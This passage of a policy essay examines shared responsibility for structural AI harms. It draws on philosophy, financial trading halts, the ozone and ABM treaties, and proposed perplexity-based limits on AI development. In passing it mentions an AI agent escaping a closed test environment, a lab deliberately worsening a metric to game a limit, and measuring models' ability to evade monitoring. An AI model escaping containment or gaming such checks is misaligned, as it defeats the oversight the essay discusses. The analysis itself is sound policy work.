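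Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument relies on much the same test, so this limits what anyone can conclude from it. The test can show that stopping Alice alone would not have saved the house, but not that Alice is innocent. If someone else would have done the same thing, that may be a good reason to look for a remedy elsewhere, but it does little to excuse the person who did it.

### A thousand small wrongs

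Either fire could have burned down the house by itself. Many structural harms instead come from contributions that are each too small for anyone to notice, such as one more cover letter written by AI.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and is retold in the New Statesman. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns up the current on one victim a thousand times, in tiny steps that add up to agony. Later, each torturer instead turns up the current on every victim by a single step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

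The torturers are surely still doing wrong, and there are at least two ways to explain why. One is that effects count even when nobody can notice them. A torturer who adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand people has done about as much harm as when he tortured one person. The other explanation is that his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause great harm. This also covers Alice and Helen, whose individual acts made no difference.

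Parfit used both ideas in 1984. Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit thought it was a mistake to count only the effects of the particular act, and that he based this mainly on intuitions about cases like the two fires. But in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine," because we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. The point about unnoticeable effects does not depend on that appeal.

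Small chances can matter in the same way as small effects. Suppose employers stop reading cover letters once 5,000 of 10,000 applicants use AI to write them, and this wastes 10,000 hours of other people's effort. An applicant who doesn't know how many others use AI has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the 5,000th, so on average his using it does an hour's harm. If AI saves him only half an hour, that is more harm than good. But once he knows that 8,000 people already use it, this calculation gives him no reason to stop.

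Christopher Kutz offers a different kind of reason in *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed at home. Kutz argues that each airman is nevertheless accountable for the deaths, however little difference he made, because he intentionally did his part in a shared project of destroying the city. A commander still bears more guilt than a navigator.

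Kutz's theory applies fairly well inside an AI company. An engineer who helps build a model, knowing that the company will release it without proper tests, is taking part in a shared project, and it's no defence that a colleague would have written the same code. The theory applies less well between companies. Rivals in a race don't share a project, since each is trying to beat the others, and the applicants on Freelancer.com had never met. Kutz recognised that harms such as pollution are harder to fit into his theory for this reason. Young's idea of political responsibility may be more useful in these cases, because it requires only that people contribute to the same process.

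### Structural injustice and AI

Several philosophers have applied Young's ideas to AI. Kasirzadeh (2022) argues that research on algorithmic fairness, as usually practised, leaves out structural injustice.

Kroll and colleagues describe one of the programs that American hospitals used to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. It used the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure contained it. Legally, this oversight looks like negligence at most. A better measure would correct the program but would not explain or remove the difference in spending.

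*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) considers algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One can ask whether the algorithm treated Black defendants fairly, but also why a high predicted risk leads to prison and what imprisonment then does to a community. The whole chain may be unjust even if nobody is to blame at any point in it. Lin and Chen (2022) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* that responsibility for making AI fair extends well beyond software engineers.

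Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, extends it further. She draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study of the people who label the data AI systems learn from, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. They often have very short contracts, extremely long hours, and pay at or below subsistence level. The work needs little equipment, so a company can easily replace anyone who refuses. Buddeberg compares them to the clothing sweatshop workers Young wrote about, and thinks that companies, governments, users and the workers themselves share responsibility for changing the system. She notes that most users don't know how much human work AI systems require.

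If responsibility is spread this widely, the people who could do most may evade their share. Maeve McKeown's revision of Young's theory helps by separating "pure" structural injustice, where everyone acts acceptably and nobody means harm, from "avoidable" injustice, where powerful agents could change the structure but fail to. Those agents bear moral responsibility for changing it. McKeown classes homelessness as avoidable, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the same label to injustices in benchmarking, the use of standard tests to compare AI models.

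An actor can also have power over an unjust process without taking part in it, or take part with little power to change it. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) argues that taking part in such a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. For example, a competition authority doesn't sell petrol, but it can do more about the price than any driver who buys it.

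Whether an injustice is avoidable is partly a factual question, and powerful agents have an interest in the answer. The leading AI companies are among the most powerful organisations in the world, but each can say that it would lose its leading position if it acted alone. If true, this may excuse a company for not stopping alone, but it does not excuse failing to seek an agreement with the others.

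### Did somebody know?

Blaming the structure is most convincing as an excuse when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kroll and colleagues think this is rarer than people suppose. They reviewed research on disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concluded that people usually knew about the hazards but were kept from acting by social, political and economic pressures. They therefore reject the common idea that such disasters are freak accidents.

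Before Challenger's last flight in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in such cold weather raised the risk of failure. The launch went ahead anyway because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own models showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. It then changed the assumptions. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money.

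These cases don't show how often people ignore warnings without any harm, because Kroll and colleagues started from disasters. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that someone gave a warning in nine of the ten. If someone also gave a warning in 600 of the 990 projects that went well, then only about 1.5% of the projects with warnings ended in disaster. That is still almost six times the rate for the other projects, so a sensible manager would have looked into a warning, but a manager who went ahead after looking was not necessarily reckless. The engineers' warning about Challenger was much stronger evidence, because it concerned a particular danger on a particular day.

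Kroll and colleagues' examples suggest that structure and fault often go together. Pressure to grow may explain why the bank's staff changed their model, but they still changed it. Young likewise rejected the assumption that someone's situation can be explained by personal responsibility or by social structure, but not both. Mathias Risse, who reviewed her book *Responsibility for Justice*, thought she was obviously right but that her point settled little about which policies would work.

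Pressure can reduce a person's blame without removing it. A junior analyst who would lose her job for reporting bad news has a better excuse than the executive who would fire her, because the executive can change the conditions she works under. A chief executive in a race has less freedom than he would as a monopolist, but usually more than anyone who works for him.

Blame also makes it harder to learn from mistakes, because people who fear punishment hide them. Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with good safety records often investigate failures without treating blame as the main remedy, but they also want companies to face consequences for ignoring documented hazards. These aims are compatible if an organisation is lenient with people who report a problem and strict with people who bury the report.

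This requires managers who want to hear bad news. Kroll and colleagues report that Meta's chief operating officer called her conference room "Only Good News". They also cite testimony from Frances Haugen, a former employee, that Meta's researchers found Instagram's algorithms were affecting teenage girls' mental health, and that the company systematically ignored the findings. If she is right, "recklessness" describes Meta's conduct better than "accident", no matter how much pressure it faced from competitors.

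## What can reduce structural risk?

A manager who rewards employees for reporting problems can make one company safer. But if its competitors still gain by cutting corners on safety, somebody has to change the conditions they all share. Governments can change how much companies gain from risky choices. The operator of a market or network can change how its members interact. Rivals can agree on limits and check that the others keep to them, and a society can get better at coping with changes that nobody prevents. People have tried all of these approaches with other technologies and had mixed results.

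### Making carelessness expensive

According to Kolt (2024), AI companies spend too little on safety because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full cost of any harm to society. Regulation can penalise careless work before anyone gets hurt, while liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards.

The race between two hostile laboratories, each of which values the other's safe win at only 0.4, shows why it matters whether a penalty comes before or after the harm. A certain penalty of 0.23 for working fast would make careful work the better choice whatever the other laboratory did. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to be twice as large. If instead the winner paid damages only when its system caused a disaster, the damages would have to exceed 1.8 to persuade either laboratory to slow down, because when both work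 fast, each has only a 12.5% chance of winning and then causing a disaster. That is almost twice the value of winning, and a company can't pay more than it has. Narayanan and Kapoor add that liability works poorly when nobody is certain what caused a harm, which is usually the case with structural risks.

Regulation depends on inspectors, who have incentives too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a common fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. Auditors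 who worked under both arrangements were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

### Stopping the market for fifteen minutes

American regulators responded to the 2010 crash partly by changing trading rules. Five weeks later, they approved a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of its band. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. The old rules required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the crash did not trigger them. Under the new rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

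A trading halt interrupts the loop in which programs sell because other programs are selling, and gives slower buyers time to notice that prices are low. But it can also cause the rush to sell that it is supposed to prevent, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. Their selling brings the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect.

China may have seen an extreme case. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rules. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone who could not sell before the first halt had to hurry to sell as soon as it ended.

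The American limits are further apart. The market reached the 7% limit four times in March 2020 but never the 13% limit, although prices fell further after some of the halts. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, and found no significant magnet effect. The finding is encouraging, but the exchanges were judging their own rules from four halts in one month, when the Federal Reserve was also intervening.

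Trading pauses for individual securities worked less well on 24 August 2015, when 471 shares and funds were paused a total of 1,278 times. Traders could not easily value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused, so pauses in shares made fund prices less reliable.

Rules like these could also apply to AI systems that react to one another. In the imaginary electricity grid, the swings grow when more than 40,000 homes respond at once. A rule that let only half of the 50,000 homes respond in any minute would make the swings die out, even if no home's software improved.

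### Two treaties

Unlike exchanges, countries have no regulator above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out conditions for shared rules: an agreed problem, a clear line, monitoring and credible punishment. The two precedents they cite, the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, met these conditions in very different ways.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Each country got the full benefit of its own cheap refrigerators but suffered only part of the damage. Chemists described the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The treaty at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments replaced this with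 a complete ban from 1996, gave poorer countries more time, and set up a fund to help them pay.

The treaty penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading CFCs with them, so staying out became less attractive with each country that joined. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty originally covered. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

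Monitoring worked even when some producers cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. By 2019, emissions had fallen again. The scientists did not need permission to enter Chinese factories, because the gas spreads through air that anyone can test.

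Cutting CFCs was also easier than stopping an arms race. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if it acted alone. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. But an AI laboratory that gives up its most capable model has no substitute that would earn as much.

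The arms race behind the ABM Treaty of 1972 is closer to a race between laboratories. If one superpower built a defence against missiles, the other would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed not to defend their whole territory. After a 1974 amendment, each could have one site with at most 100 interceptors. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything from them.

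In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied for years that this was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Monitoring revealed the problem quickly, but the remedy took much longer. The only real penalty available to the United States was to abandon the treaty too.

Either side could withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice if it thought its supreme interests were at stake. The United States gave notice in December 2001, because it wanted a defence against countries such as North Korea, and left in June 2002. The treaty had lasted almost 30 years, but it did not stop either side from adding thousands of warheads in its first decade. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Russia's new silo-based missile and its nuclear torpedo as answers to the American withdrawal.

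### A speed limit for AI

Leading AI companies began to discuss limiting their own AI development in autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

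The suggested yardstick comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads a text it has not seen before and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Better models have lower scores. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects important new abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's own test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

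The recent pace of AI progress leaves little time to negotiate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

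The companies seem to agree on much of the problem. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Governments are further apart. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White described policymakers in September as struggling to find a consensus.

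It is harder to agree on where the limits should be. Downes (2026), in a comment on OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki suggests what a laboratory might have to achieve first, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be.

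Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but thinks that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report his comparison of four OpenAI models:

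| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that under such a limit, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

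A company could also make its score worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

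Even honestly reported perplexity scores can mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is equally good. This is easy to fix by testing every model on the same text and dividing its total log loss by the text's length in characters instead of tokens.

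Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance and the rules can improve over time. They treat the missing second stage as a reason to add more limits. Kaplan, too, would track other measures alongside loss, including the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to set clear limits on them. For example, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power companies use for making AI more capable. To stop companies from relabelling that work, they would rather count some harmless projects than miss some important ones.

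### Who would check, and what would happen to a cheat?

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal leaves both questions open. Outsiders can see a radar from space or detect a gas in the air, but a training run has no equivalent sign, so checking one would require access to the company.

Anthropic has allowed some outside evaluation. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research there. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason in a race, but without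 the evidence rivals have to take much of the result on trust. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays these evaluators.

A limit on training stronger models would need penalties partly because a laboratory could keep finding better methods under it, then catch up very quickly once it broke the agreement or someone lifted the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. Thieves could also steal the methods. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars partly because they take years to build, so neither side could put up a national defence within the six months' notice required to withdraw. A laboratory with a year's worth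 of unused methods might need far less time to catch up. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile unless faster progress later did more harm than the extra time did good. They would also limit work on the methods.

Promises without penalties might be enough among laboratories that are willing to be careful as long as the others are. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause carried "a real competitive cost". A laboratory that cares mainly about winning would have to be bound by law. Amodei seems to accept this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Governments might also have to approve a voluntary agreement, because competition authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back their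 products.

### Living with the change

Other remedies accept that powerful AI will spread and try to reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, traces harm from an AI system's development through its spread and use to its effects on society. Most AI policy tries to control the early stages by limiting what companies build or who can get it. That becomes harder as more developers can build such systems, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation acts on the later stages by making a harmful use less likely, stopping it from doing damage, or repairing the damage afterwards. For AI-assisted hacking, that could mean prosecuting hackers, fixing vulnerable software and keeping backups.

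Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience. They borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and emphasise that this need not mean keeping everything as it was. Some of their measures should help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and a healthy free press. They also recommend competition between developers and openly released models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

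Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. People responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying for reports of flaws, and using automated tools that could already find flaws on a scale no human could match. They did not respond by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a while. They expect restrictions on AI models to gain at most a few months before others have the same capabilities, and would use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids.

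In autumn 2026, AI systems found serious flaws in the core infrastructure of the internet, and the disclosure of these flaws led to an urgent effort to repair it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) mentions the name "Black October" for this period. In one sense resilience worked, since defenders fixed many flaws and Britain's cyber security agency thought good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the hurried repairs apparently brought down a classified network at the NSA, and curl's payments for bug reports, a standard resilience measure, attracted a huge number of worthless reports. Defences also need spare capacity, and they have to change when AI changes how people respond to them.

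Resilience also works better against some risks than others. Backups will help a hospital recover from an attack, but they won't help a state that has lost its ability to retaliate, or people whose work nobody needs any more. Resilience also takes time to build. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because slowing down defenders would be dangerous if AI is not a normal technology.

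### Too slow and too vague?

Some structural remedies are slow. The treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the first warning about them. The American trading pauses for individual shares took five weeks to introduce, because a regulator already had the authority to order them, what had happened was clear from the records, and the exchanges knew how to stop trading. So the delay comes mostly from building institutions and agreeing on the problem, and much less from the remedy being structural.

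Existing rules may also leave gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits on that duty and warns that some incidents may go unreported.

Critics can fairly call a proposal to "improve incentives" or "strengthen democracy" vague, but not a 7% threshold or a limit of 100 interceptors. Resilience is more open to this criticism than those limits are, because it requires many agencies to do many things. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not known for doing this well, and think this is one reason why restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

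### Do limits protect the companies that propose them?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to policies that keep AI in a few hands, because such policies reduce competition, and when many products depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all. OpenAI itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

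Different limits affect competition differently, though. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence favours the largest companies, which can most easily afford it. A ceiling on capability stops the leaders first and lets others catch up. The leaders may still benefit if they can accumulate better methods in the meantime, which is another reason to worry about the overhang.

A limit can also be a good idea even if a company supports it out of self-interest. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international controls in 1986, and it could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The controls still helped the ozone layer. Nobody had to trust DuPont, because independent scientists could measure the ozone and governments wrote the rules. Public rules and outside inspectors would protect against incumbents better than rejecting every limit they propose.

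### When it is better to fix one agent

Measures aimed at a single actor are usually better than collective measures, such as treaties, when that actor causes most of the risk, when nobody is likely to take its place, or when it can easily remove the danger by itself. For example, a company can immediately repair a test environment that an AI agent has escaped from, or a flawed reinforcement learning exercise, whatever its rivals do. Single-actor measures are also worth taking while slower remedies are still under negotiation.

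Stock markets had a case like this two years after the crash. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The new trading pauses did not prevent the loss, though a second technician checking the eighth server probably would have.
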